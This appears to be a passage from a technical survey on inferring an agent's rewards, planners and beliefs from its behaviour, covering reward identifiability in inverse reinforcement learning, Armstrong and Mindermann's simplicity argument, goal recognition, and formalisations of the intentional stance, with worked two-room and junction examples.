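With $v = (0,10)$, leaving the second room has by far the highest immediate reward of any action, yet the system still stays there 80% of the time. Leaving earns 8.39 and leads to a room worth 0. Staying earns 0.78 and keeps the system in a room worth 10, which is discounted to 9 one step later, for a total of 9.78. The difference is 1.39, or ln 4, which makes staying four times as likely as leaving.

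Compared with the first column, the reward is 9 lower for entering the second room, 10 higher for leaving it, and 1 higher for each step spent waiting there. If the system leaves one step after entering, discounting reduces the extra 10 to 9, which exactly offsets the lower reward for entering. If it waits, the extra 1 per step makes up for the delay in receiving the 10. The discounted changes therefore add up to zero for any pattern of visits.

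Such changes are called potential shaping. We choose a number $\Phi(s)$, called the potential, for every state $s$, and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward of each move from $s$ to $s'$. In the discounted sum of rewards along any path, each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Since every course of action from $s_0$ gains this same amount, the agent has no reason to act differently. In the example, $\Phi = -v$.

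### When the remaining ambiguity is harmless

The two rewards in the table imply different preferences for the system, but they rank the policies the same way. If the system starts in the first room, then under both rewards the discounted total is −2.23 for always staying and −16.09 for always going. If it starts in the second room, both totals are 10 higher under the second reward than under the first. We can therefore use either reward to choose a policy for the system in these two rooms.

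Skalse and Abate turn this into a general comparison of behavioural models. They call one model less ambiguous than another if it separates every pair of rewards that the other separates, and some further pairs as well. They compare three models:

- **Optimality.** The agent takes only the best actions.
- **Boltzmann rationality.** The agent works out the value of each action as if it would behave optimally afterwards, and then chooses by the softmax rule.
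- **Entropy maximisation.** The agent is the one that Cao and colleagues study, which takes its own future randomness into account.

Two rewards are indistinguishable under either of the last two models exactly when they differ by potential shaping, by a redistribution of reward among possible next states that keeps the average the same, or by both. For example, if an action leads to each of two rooms with probability 1/2, a reward of 1 on arrival in either room has the same effect as a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other.

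All rewards in such a fibre rank all policies in the same order, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. The optimality model is more ambiguous, because we can lower the reward of any action the agent never takes, by any amount, and still explain its behaviour. If we know all the optimal actions, we can recover the set of optimal policies, but generally not the order of the other policies. An observer therefore learns more from a softmax agent's mistakes than from flawless behaviour, because the frequency of each mistake shows how much worse it is than the best action.

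Two equally ambiguous models can still lead to different rewards. Suppose the system stays in the first room with probability 0.8 and in the second with probability 0.5. The reward for arriving in the second room is then 0.42 higher under the Boltzmann model than under the entropy model. An entropy maximiser values the second room partly because it can act more randomly there, but a Boltzmann-rational agent gains nothing from randomness, so a higher reward has to make up the difference.

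### Changing the discount factor or the environment

The deposit in the example breaks even only at a discount factor of 0.9 and with doors that work as described. If either changes, the two rewards predict different behaviour. The table below shows how often the system stays in the second room. In the last row, a revolving door returns it to the second room whenever it tries to leave.

| Conditions | Reward with $v = (0, 0)$ | Reward with $v = (0, 10)$ |
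|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.9 | 80% | 80% |
| Discount factor 0.89 | 80% | 76% |
| Discount factor 0.5 | 80% | 4% |
| Discount factor 0.9, revolving door | 80% | 0.05% |

An impatient system with the second reward leaves at once, because it gives less weight to keeping a valuable room. With the revolving door, the system loses nothing by leaving, and it collects 8.39 repeatedly.

Cao and colleagues prove a general result for two softmax agents with the same reward but different discount factors or environments. Their condition is that if two functions $w$ and $\tilde w$ satisfy

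$$w(s) - \gamma\,E[w(s')] = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma\,\tilde E[\tilde w(s')]$$

for all states and actions, then at least one of them is constant. The tildes mark the second agent's discount factor and transitions. Each side of the equation is a change of reward that leaves one agent's policy as it was, so the condition means that only the addition of a constant leaves both policies unchanged. If it holds, then either no reward fits both policies or the reward is unique up to a constant. The observer can therefore also discover that the agents do not share a reward.

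In the two-room example, any two different discount factors meet the condition. The condition fails for every pair if actions never affect the next state. Suppose the system's two states are day and night, which alternate whatever it does. Adding 5 to every reward at night doesn't change its behaviour at any discount factor, because its actions can't affect when night comes.

The condition also leaves a practical problem, as the second row of the table shows. If the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.89, the observer must distinguish 80% from 76%, even though the two rewards for leaving the room differ by 10. This takes several hundred observations in that room. Discount factors are part of the agent, so an experimenter usually cannot set them and may not know them.

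Changing the environment is more practical, but it works only because $r(s,a)$ doesn't depend on where an action leads. With the revolving door, we assumed that the system gets 8.39 for trying to leave. If it gets 8.39 only for reaching the first room, it still has its deposit when the door turns it back, and it stays 80% of the time as before. The theorems of Skalse and Abate imply that potential shaping that depends on the next state preserves softmax policies in every environment, so rearranging the doors can't reveal it. The observer therefore has to know whether the system values trying to leave or reaching the first room.

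### Restricting the possible rewards

The observer can also shrink the fibre by assuming more about the reward. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the system has a fixed number of steps, that its reward stays the same throughout, and that each action always has the same effect. A deadline partly substitutes for a second discount factor, because the future counts for less as the end approaches. In the example, a system in the second room on its last step leaves with probability 0.2 under the first reward and above 0.999 under the second.

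Their argument has two steps. First, when actions have predictable outcomes and $\lambda = 1$, an entropy maximiser follows each path with a probability proportional to the exponential of the path's total reward. The observer can therefore use the path frequencies to infer the total rewards of all paths from the same start, up to a constant. Second, the observer splits these totals into rewards for single actions by solving a system of linear equations, which works only if the paths are varied enough.

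If every state-action pair can be reached from every other, the equations have a unique solution, up to a constant, exactly when the number of steps is large enough and the environment is aperiodic. An environment is aperiodic if no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop. An action that leaves the state unchanged is a loop of length 1, so the "stay" action makes the two-room environment aperiodic. Kim and colleagues recommend that neuroscientists who want to learn a mouse's preferences build the maze so that the mouse can stay where it is.

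In a periodic environment, some ambiguity remains. Suppose the system must change rooms at every step and its only choice is between a red door and a blue door. If we add 1 to the rewards for both doors in the first room and subtract $1/\gamma$ from the rewards for both doors in the second, the changes cancel on every round trip, whichever doors the system uses.

Randomness can also prevent behaviour from revealing a reward. In another example by Kim and colleagues, the next state is completely random whatever the agent does, and one state pays 10 more than the others. The agent cannot make that state more likely, so it behaves as if all states were equal. Cao and colleagues extend the positive result to random environments where the actions' effects differ enough that, from each state, there are as many linearly independent transition distributions as possible next states.

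Another restriction is to let the reward depend only on the current state. This can identify the reward up to a constant even without a deadline, but many policies then cannot be explained by any reward. In the two-room example, a system that usually stays in a room must value that room more than the other. The 80% system usually stays in whichever room it is in, so it would have to value each room more than the other, and no reward of this kind explains it.

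For two rooms, the formula of Cao and colleagues implies that the two probabilities of staying must add up to 1. A system that stays with probability 0.8 in the first room and 0.2 in the second meets this requirement. Its reward is unique up to a constant, and the first room is worth 1.54 more per step than the second. The restriction makes the map from rewards to policies injective up to that constant but no longer surjective, so observed behaviour can refute the restriction.

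### Letting the observer choose the environments

Amin and Singh return to optimal agents with rewards that depend only on the state, and ask what an observer can learn by designing the environments. They separate ambiguity that a better experiment can remove from ambiguity in how we write the reward down. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change which policies are optimal in any environment, so no experiment can determine the reward's scale or offset.

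Their method first finds the best and the worst state. In each experiment, the observer pairs up the candidate states and lets the agent choose one from each pair, which halves the number of candidates. In each remaining state, the observer then lets the agent either stay there for good or take a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best state otherwise. If the agent is indifferent at $\alpha = 0.3$, the state's value lies 70% of the way from the worst state's value to the best's. The observer can find this point to any precision by repeatedly halving the range of $\alpha$, and a single experiment can test all the states at once.

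The number of experiments grows only with $\log(d/\epsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\epsilon$ the permitted error. With 100 states and an error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, 21 experiments are enough. But an observer can rarely change the world so freely, so Amin and Singh also consider a 10 × 10 grid where the observer can only add walls. One square has a reward of 10, five have a reward of 1, and the rest have 0. They tried 100 mazes, each on its own, with several settings of a standard method. Even with the best combination of maze and settings, the largest error in the inferred rewards was above 5.

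Observing an agent in several mazes can reveal more about its rewards. If the agent passes through square y on the shortest path to square x, it may or may not value y. But if it stops at y in another maze, where the walls make the path to x long, then y has its own reward, and the distances indicate how large that reward is.

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) let the observer add known rewards to the agent's own. In each state the agent chooses between staying and moving to a reference state, and the observer varies the bonus for staying until the agent's choice changes. Because the bonuses have known units, they also fix the scale of the agent's reward, leaving only an added constant undetermined. The observer can also detect an agent with no preferences of its own, because its choices follow only the bonuses.

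If someone else chooses the tasks, neither kind of experiment is available, and the same task might come up every time. Amin and colleagues show that an assistant can still learn to act on a person's behalf. The assistant proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one whenever the proposal falls short by more than $\epsilon$. This happens at most on the order of $d^2\log(d/\epsilon)$ times, even if the assistant never identifies the reward. The assistant errs only on tasks where the remaining candidate rewards disagree, and each error eliminates some of them.

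### When the assumed model is slightly wrong

All these results require the observer to know how the agent turns rewards into behaviour. Skalse and Abate find that even a mild error in the assumed discount factor or transition function can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

In the two-room example, suppose the true discount factor is 0.9 but the observer assumes 0.89. The formula gives a reward for every $v$, and all of these rewards reproduce the 80% policy at 0.89. Take $v = (0, 1000)$. At the true discount factor, the terms in $v$ no longer cancel, and every arrival in the second room is worth an extra 10. A system with this reward would almost always leave the first room and almost never leave the second. With $v = (0, -1000)$, it would do the opposite. A smaller error in the discount factor has the same effect if $v$ is proportionally larger, so no error is small enough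 to be safe for every reward in the fibre.

An algorithm that prefers small rewards would choose neither of these. But all the rewards fit the data equally well, so that preference comes from the algorithm, and the system's true reward need not be small. A wrong transition function also leads to errors in the inferred reward. If "go" fails once in 100 attempts and the observer assumes it always works, then with $v = (0, 1000)$ the inferred reward for going is off by 9 in each room.

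The agent may also discount in a way that no choice of $\gamma$ can match. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a person deciding whether to buy a gym membership. Buying has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30, and going home 0. The person discounts hyperbolically, dividing a reward that is $t$ steps away by $1 + t$. According to much research in psychology, this fits human behaviour better than discounting by a constant factor per step.

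Before a person buys the membership, the plan to exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it is better than going home. After they buy it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. Someone who does not foresee this change of mind buys the membership and never uses it.

An observer who assumes ordinary discounting and optimal choices has to explain why the person buys the membership and then goes home. If going home is worth 0, buying the membership cannot have a negative reward, so the observer concludes that the person does not mind paying for it. Skalse and Abate prove that even if the observer knows the person's discounting rule, behaviour does not in general contain enough information about the reward to identify the right optimal policy. Under ordinary discounting, by contrast, the ambiguity about the reward is harmless in the original environment.

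### What a reward function cannot express

Cao and colleagues show that every policy without zeros has a reward function, but not every goal can be expressed as one. A goal can also concern how actions in different states fit together. Suppose a system in the two rooms has the goal of either always staying or always going, with both equally good. No reward function makes exactly these two policies optimal. If both are optimal, then staying and going are both optimal in each room. Any combination of optimal actions is also optimal, so staying in the first room and going from the second would be optimal too.

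A reward function also can't meet the weaker requirement that both consistent policies earn more than both inconsistent ones, because in a Markov decision process we can improve any policy that is not optimal by changing its action in a single state. If "always go" is not optimal, then changing its action in one of the rooms gives an inconsistent policy that does at least as well from every start and better from some. Skalse and Abate mention further examples, from their earlier work, of natural preferences that no reward function can express.

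An observer of the consistent system might see it always staying and infer a reward for staying. That reward explains the observed policy perfectly, but it ranks "always go" below the inconsistent policies, whereas the system would rank the inconsistent policies last.

Goals that involve the past cause a similar problem. Suppose a night watchman stays in a room for four rounds, moves to the other room on the fifth, and then starts counting again. He stays 80% of the time in each room, so the rewards in the table reproduce his frequencies. But a softmax agent with either reward would move on two consecutive rounds 4% of the time, and the watchman never does. If the state includes the number of rounds since his last move, a reward function can describe his behaviour as closely as we like. An observer who records only the room has no reason to suspect that the count matters until they look at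 the order of his choices.

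## When rationality and beliefs are also unknown

So far we have inferred rewards from behaviour by assuming we know the rule the agent uses to turn rewards into actions, such as optimal choice or the softmax rule. For most people and many machines we don't know this rule, so we have to infer both the rule and the goal from the same behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the rule a planner. It takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy, so it includes all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ are compatible with an observed policy $\pi$ if

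$$p(R) = \pi.$$

If we know nothing about the planner, the fibre of a policy $\pi$ includes every possible reward function, because some planner returns $\pi$ whatever the reward.

At the junction, three candidate goals (left, right and no preference) and three possible probabilities of going left (0.8, 0.5 and 0.2) give 3³ = 27 planners, including the forward maps A and B. Pairing each planner with each goal gives 81 pairs, of which 27 produce 0.8/0.2. Each goal appears in 9 of those 27, so if we considered all 81 pairs equally likely, we would learn nothing about the system's goal from its behaviour.

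This matters to anyone who wants to act on the system's behalf. Suppose the reward for each exit can be anything from −1 to 1, and an assistant has to choose an exit for the system. In the worst case, it picks an exit worth −1 when the other is worth 1, and loses 2. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1, and no strategy does better. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever policy the assistant follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

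### Three explanations of one distribution

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs that we can construct for any policy. They work with deterministic policies, but versions of all three also exist for the 0.8/0.2 system:

| Planner | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax rule at temperature 1 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| The same rule, but favouring low rewards | −0.69 | 0.69 |
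| Returns 0.8/0.2 whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the system wants to go left. In the second, it wants to go right and is systematically bad at getting what it wants. In the third, it wants nothing. In the deterministic version, the first planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function assigns 1 to the action the policy takes in each state and 0 to every other action.

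Changing the environment often helps us narrow down the reward when the planner is known, but it doesn't help here. The first two systems differ only in two changes of sign, which cancel in every environment. If we move the food that one wants and the other wants to avoid, both change their behaviour in the same way. The third planner can have a built-in response to every environment.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if two explanations always make the same predictions, no observation can change their relative probability. We can use either one for predictions, but an assistant that helps the first system go left would be working against the second.

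### Why simplicity does not exclude them

These explanations may seem contrived, so we might try to rule them out by preferring simple pairs. We usually choose among many hypotheses this way. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, and we choose a smooth one.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it, which is known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument has four steps:

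1. Given a program for any compatible pair, a few more lines of code apply the planner to the reward and output the policy. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy.
2. Given a program for the policy, a few more lines output any of the three pairs above. For the third one, the code only has to say "return this policy for every reward" and set all rewards to zero.
3. The three pairs are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be.
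4. Reversing both signs in the true pair also takes only a few more lines, so a pair with exactly the opposite reward is about as simple as the true one.

Suppose the shortest program for the policy has 10,000 bits and each conversion adds at most 50. Every compatible pair then needs at least 9,950 bits, while the three pairs need at most 10,050. The true pair can be at most 100 bits shorter than any of the three, but it could be thousands of bits longer.

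The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, meaning one in which all these conversions are short. This excludes a language designed to express the true pair in a single character, but we could only design such a language if we already knew the pair. Pairs that are "about as simple" as each other can also differ greatly in probability. The usual simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every additional bit, so a difference of 10 bits makes one pair about a thousand times as likely as another. The theorem doesn't establish which pair is more likely, and the answer can change with the language.

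Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the other three. They argue that a realistic planner has to specify the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include the size of the effect for each. It would also have to settle questions that the policy leaves open, since people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and individuals change their minds about which choices are rational.

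If the conjecture is false, simplicity still doesn't select the true pair, because step 3 limits how much simpler that pair can be than the others. The proof also allows the shortest program for the policy to work by running the true planner on the true reward. The program for the third pair would then contain the real goal, but the pair would represent the resulting behaviour as a fixed habit.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Requiring a simple reward favours the third pair, whose rewards are all zero, and requiring a simple planner favours the first two. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but it still allows a combination that uses the third pair by day and the first by night, since we can divide the complexity between planner and reward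 as we like.

### One bet, two combinations of belief and desire

Most people would dismiss the idea of a system that always works against its own goal. Armstrong and Mindermann also give a poker example in which both explanations are ordinary human ones.

Alice and Bob are the last two players in a hand. Alice has two kings, and the shared cards are a king, a queen, two tens and a seven. She loses only if Bob has the other two tens, which is one of the 990 pairs of cards he could hold. But Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice can fold, or she can call, in which case the better hand wins.

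She may want to win money. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win a large pot. What she should do depends on what she wants and on whom she expects to win:

| | Thinks her hand is better | Thinks Bob's hand is better |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the money | Call | Fold |
| Wants Bob to win | Fold | Call |

Alice calls. This rules out two of the four combinations, but both desires and both beliefs are still possible.

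Our conclusions depend on our prior assumptions. Suppose we think 95% of players in Alice's position want the money, and 90% think they have the better hand, whatever they want. Her call then raises the odds that she wants the money from 19 to 1 to 171 to 1. If we had no idea what she believed and gave each belief a probability of 50%, the odds would stay at 19 to 1.

More evidence might help, such as a hand in which Alice knows Bob's cards. But she might play to win the earlier hands so that Bob enjoys beating a strong opponent at the end. We could also ask her, but people have good reasons to hide both their poker strategy and whom they are attracted to.

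### Assumptions about mistakes

People nevertheless often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to human observers too, so they conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation. They call these normative assumptions and compare their result to Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is.

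A weak assumption can be enough in a simple case. If we assume that the system at the junction takes the better exit more than half of the time, and takes each exit equally often when it has no preference, we can infer from the 0.8/0.2 split that it wants to be on the left. This assumption excludes both the system that favours low rewards and the one with a fixed habit. But if the assumption is wrong, we can't tell from the data.

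The experiment with the social security numbers shows how such an assumption works for people. Most of us would say that these digits have nothing to do with how much someone values chocolate, so we attribute their effect to the planner. Someone else could say that people with high digits value chocolate more. Both descriptions predict the same purchases, but only the first implies that correcting for the effect would help these people.

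We might instead learn the planner from tasks where we already know the goal. Suppose we know that the system wants to be on the right on some days, and that it goes left with probability 0.2 on those days. This leaves 9 of the 27 planners. If the system then goes left with probability 0.8 on a day when we don't know its goal, we can rule out "right". "Left" and "no preference" are each still compatible with three planners. To tell these two goals apart, we also need to know what the system does when it has no preference, or to assume that its mistakes follow a pattern across goals.

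Methods that learn a model of people's errors add an assumption of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss one they consider promising, which starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it until it fits the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. This method can avoid the strange pairs because it starts far from them, so the starting point acts as a normative assumption. If it started from a planner that favours low rewards, the same adjustments could lead to the opposite goal.

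### Recognising the goals of biased agents

Recent work on goal recognition shows how much known goals can help. In this task, an observer sees the beginning of an agent's path and infers which of several candidate goals the agent is pursuing. Most methods assume that the agent behaves almost optimally.

*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of someone who leaves home for either a grocery store in the northeast or a workplace in the southeast. Two routes to the store are equally short, and this person always takes the one that starts north, through a park. If they set off to the east, a method that assumes only that behaviour is optimal assigns both destinations the same probability, but an observer who knows their habits would predict the workplace.

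GRAIL learns these habits from earlier trips with known destinations. For each candidate goal, it trains a policy to imitate the recorded behaviour. It then compares the start of a new path with what each policy would have done, and chooses the goal whose policy fits best.

Elhadad and colleagues tested a version of the example on a 9 × 9 grid with two goals. From the first 20–40% of each path, all three variants of GRAIL identified every goal correctly. A method based on optimal policies scored about 0.3 to 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect, no better than guessing. GRAIL also did better when the agent made unnecessary turns and there were six possible goals. Its scores were still low when 10% of the path was visible, at 0.42 to 0.47, against 0.31 for the other method. The optimal-policy method was slightly better when the agent took the shortest path without unnecessary turns and there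 were two goals.

GRAIL measures the planner's output $p(R)$ separately for every candidate goal, then compares the new behaviour with the results. The labels on the earlier trips provide information that behaviour alone cannot. If someone had swapped all the labels, GRAIL would fit the recorded paths just as well but get every goal wrong. It also needs a complete list of goals. Elhadad and colleagues have so far tested it only in simulations with artificial biases.

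The person may take the detour through the park because they enjoy the park, which would make it part of their goal, or just because they are used to that route. Both explanations predict the same walk, so GRAIL can recognise the destination without determining whether the detour is a mistake. But to suggest a better route, a navigation app would have to determine which explanation is true.

### Looking inside the system

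The three pairs for the junction produce the same behaviour in different ways, so we might be able to distinguish them by looking inside the system. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with two programs that Alice could be running. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Both programs call in this hand, but anyone who can read the code will conclude that Alice wants money if she is running the first and wants Bob to win if she is running the second.

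This works only if the parts of the program mean what their names suggest. If the variable called "chance of winning" contained Bob's chance of winning, the first program would be the one whose goal is to lose. A brain has no variable names, so we would have to find out what each part represents, for example by checking how it responds to different cards and what Alice does when it changes. This evidence could distinguish between explanations that predict the same bets, but we would still need to decide which internal states count as beliefs and which as desires.

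### Predicting an agent with unknown beliefs

Suppose we do know what a system wants but not what it believes. As the example of the medical AI illustrated, we may then be unable to predict its choices in a new situation. Bellot and colleagues calculate how much we can still say under four assumptions:

- The system acts as if it had a causal model of its environment.
- It chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to this model.
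- The model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the original environment.
- The observer can see the utility that the system obtains.

In the example, the AI chooses between two treatments for patients who also take a second drug that sets their blood pressure to a fixed level. In the original data, 40% of patients already have the blood pressure that this drug produces. All of them do well on treatment 1, and half do well on treatment 0. The drug changes nothing for these patients, so the AI must expect the same results for them as before.

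The AI could believe anything about the other 60%, so it may expect treatment 1 to score anywhere from 0.4 to 1, and treatment 0 anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. The advantage of treatment 1 must therefore lie between −0.4 and 0.8. If more than two thirds of patients already had this blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the whole range would be positive and we could be sure that the AI would choose treatment 1.

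The calculation requires data on both treatments, so the AI must have used each at least some of the time. Randomness in its behaviour is useful because if it always chose the same treatment, we would have no data on what happens after the other.

Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions:

| Assumption | Possible advantage of treatment 1 |
|---|---|
| The AI's beliefs match the data and we observe its utility | −0.4 to 0.8 |
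| The AI's beliefs differ from the data by up to 0.1 | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| The AI pursues a related goal that counts at least 90% of good outcomes as good | −0.64 to 0.82 |
| The AI's goal may be unrelated to the outcomes we observe | −1 to 1 |

The second row measures the difference by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. In the last row, we can't learn anything from the data about what the AI will do. The same is true if we know the AI's goal, but the AI learns that its environment has changed and we don't know how.

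Some beliefs can't be inferred from behaviour even in the original environment. For example, the AI might think its decisions are fair, meaning that a patient would have had the same expected outcome if they had belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that behaviour is always consistent with the AI believing this, and also with it believing that there is a large difference. Beliefs about harm are easier to bound. Only 40% of patients do well on treatment 0, so the AI can't believe that more than 40% would have done well on it but badly on treatment 1.

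### Recovering beliefs from known goals

If we can give an agent many different goals and watch how it pursues them, we can learn much more about its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that we can recover an approximate model of the environment from the policy of any agent that is good enough at a wide range of multi-step tasks. They point out that this completes a set of three problems. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model of the environment, inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from the policy and the model, and their method derives the model from the policy and the goal.

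Suppose the door between two rooms sometimes jams, and we want to find out how often it opens by watching an agent that knows. We give the agent a choice between two tasks, and it has to commit to one by pressing a button:

- **Red button:** the door has to open at most $k$ times in the next 10 attempts.
- **Blue button:** the door has to open more than $k$ times.

If the door opens with probability 0.7, blue has a 65% chance of success when $k$ is 6, but only a 38% chance when $k$ is 7. A perfect agent therefore switches from blue to red when $k$ goes from 6 to 7. An observer who sees this switch can conclude, without trying the door, that it opens with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74.

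Longer tasks give more precise estimates. For an agent whose chance of success is always at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible, on tasks with up to $n$ steps, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in an estimated probability $P$ is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $P = 0.7$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this is 0.07 for tasks of 100 steps and 0.02 for tasks of 1,000. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, as the agent learned to complete longer tasks, the average error fell at a similar rate, even though the agent failed completely at some tasks. But if an agent cares only about what happens immediately after its next action, its policy may reveal nothing about the probabilities, even if it acts optimally.

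The theorem is about the real environment, and the agent need not use the recovered model to make its decisions. But if we assume instead that the agent does well according to its own beliefs, the same method recovers those beliefs, whether or not they are true.

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent never randomises and can see which state it is in. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions. If the agent randomises, we look at which button it presses more often. This requires $\delta$ to be below 1/2, because an agent that always picks between two such tasks by tossing a coin achieves at least half of the best possible success rate without knowing anything about the door.

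The result holds even if the agent can't tell the rooms apart. There is no deadline, so the agent can wander at random until it has tried the door often enough, and only the choice of button requires knowledge. But the tasks must refer to what the door actually does. If they refer only to what the agent can observe, the agent may succeed without knowing how its environment works. Cifuentes also shows that for agents that don't randomise, simpler choices are enough, such as whether the door will open $r$ times in a row or jam $s$ times in a row.

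Real agents are better at some tasks than at others, so *World Models in Pieces* (2026) considers each transition separately. It examines how accurately we can recover a transition's probability from an agent that is good at the tasks involving that transition. For example, an agent might reveal a lot about the door but little about the rest of the building.

All these methods rely on the agent trying to complete the tasks it is given. An agent that wanted to fail could press either button and then stay away from the door, so its choice of button would give no evidence about how often the door opens.

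## From input and output behaviour to goals and beliefs together

Even without knowing a system's goals or beliefs, we can ask which combinations of the two would make its behaviour rational. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ask this about any system that has inputs and outputs. They assume a perfectly rational planner and let everything else vary, including the world the system believes it is in, which inverse reinforcement learning usually treats as known.

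### Transducers and imagined worlds

At every step, the system produces an action and receives a sensor value. McGregor and colleagues describe its behaviour as a transducer, which gives a probability for each possible action and turns into a new transducer once we know which action the system took and what it sensed. The 0.8/0.2 system's transducer stays the same at every step, because the system's past doesn't affect what it does next. The transducer for the night watchman who moves every fifth round does change, and after four rounds in the same room it gives a probability of 1 that he will move.

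An observer who knows the transducer knows how the system would respond to every sequence of inputs, including those it never receives. This is far more than anyone could learn by watching the system, so anything the transducer leaves ambiguous is also ambiguous in practice.

To attribute a goal and beliefs to the system, we connect it to an imagined world, called a teleo-environment. This world receives the system's actions and returns sensor values. At each step it also gives a signal that means either "success" or "nothing", which the system can't observe. The goal is to make at least one success as likely as possible. If $S(\pi,\varepsilon)$ is the probability that system $\pi$ ever succeeds in the teleo-environment $\varepsilon$, we may attribute $\varepsilon$ to $\pi$ when

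$$S(\pi,\varepsilon) \ge S(\pi',\varepsilon) \quad \text{for every possible system } \pi'.$$

The teleo-environment represents what the system believes and wants, and need not resemble its real surroundings. These beliefs and goals are hard to separate. Suppose a system always goes left. It may think there is food on the left and want it, or think the food is on the right and want to avoid it. If the system can't sense food, both explanations give the same teleo-environment, in which going left brings success. If it can, the teleo-environments differ, because only under the first explanation does the system expect to find food when it succeeds.

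### Every system is optimal for something

In a world where success never happens, every system has a success probability of 0, so all systems are optimal. *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, the companion paper with the proofs, calls this the doom environment. We can attribute it to any system, just as we can attribute a reward of zero everywhere to any policy, since that reward makes every policy optimal.

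Some attributions are less trivial. Suppose success means visiting both exits at least once, with no deadline. The 0.8/0.2 system will do this with probability 1, so it is optimal, while a system that always goes left never succeeds. But a system that tosses a fair coin or goes left 99% of the time is also optimal. The attribution explains why the 0.8/0.2 system sometimes goes right, but not why it does so 20% of the time.

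For a goal to explain the exact probabilities, no other behaviour should achieve it equally well. McGregor and colleagues prove that a teleo-environment with such a goal exists if and only if the system is deterministic.

### Why a random system is never the only optimum

Suppose the 0.8/0.2 system tosses all its coins before it starts, writes down what it will do in every possible situation, and then follows the list. This doesn't change its observable behaviour. Its probability of success is the average over all the lists it might have written, and an average can't exceed all the numbers that go into it, so at least one list does at least as well as the system itself. A system that always follows this list is deterministic and therefore different from the 0.8/0.2 system, so the 0.8/0.2 system is not the only optimum.

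If the random system is optimal, no list can do better than the average, so all the lists must do equally well, apart from exceptions with a total probability of zero. "Always left" is such an exception when the task is to visit both exits.

This framework treats the system as rational, so we can't say that it wants to go left and turns right by mistake one time in five. Any teleo-environment we attribute to it must make the occasional right turn harmless.

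### How to single out a deterministic system

For the other direction, we need a world in which one given deterministic system does better than all others. The companion paper constructs it as follows:

1. At each step, success occurs with probability 3/4.
2. If the system does anything the given system would not have done, the world turns into the doom environment.
3. The sensor values are random, so that every situation the system could face has some chance of coming up.

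The given system never triggers the second rule, so it eventually succeeds with probability 1. Any other system has some chance of deviating in some situation. That situation may come up before the first success, so such a system has some chance of never succeeding.

If we build this world for a system that always goes left, the 0.8/0.2 system has a success probability $p$ that satisfies

$$p = \tfrac34 + \tfrac14 \times 0.8 \times p,$$

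because after a failure it needs to have gone left to get another chance. This gives $p = 0.9375$.

The third rule matters because a world where night never falls can't test what the system does at night. For a similar reason, success must never become certain along the way. Once a system has definitely succeeded, its actions can't affect the result, so many behaviours will be optimal.

The same behaviour usually also has more natural explanations. Suppose each visit to the left exit yields food with probability 0.9 and each visit to the right exit with probability 0.1. The table below compares the test above with the chance of ever finding food, with and without a 10% risk that the search ends after each visit.

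| System | Food, unlimited time | Food, search may end | Test for "always left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 0.989 | 1 |
| Left with probability 0.8 | 1 | 0.966 | 0.938 |
| Always right | 1 | 0.526 | 0.75 |

The system that always goes left is the only optimal one in the last two columns. In the first column, even the system that always goes right is optimal, because it eventually finds food and there is no penalty for delay. The discounted rewards used in inverse reinforcement learning would penalise the delay.

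The last two columns also show how much the attributions for one system can differ. One describes a system looking for food, and the other a system that believes it must go left or lose all hope. McGregor and colleagues compare this with classical theorems in decision theory, which recover an agent's utilities from its preferences, up to fairly simple transformations. No comparably simple transformation seems to connect the teleo-environments that fit one behaviour.

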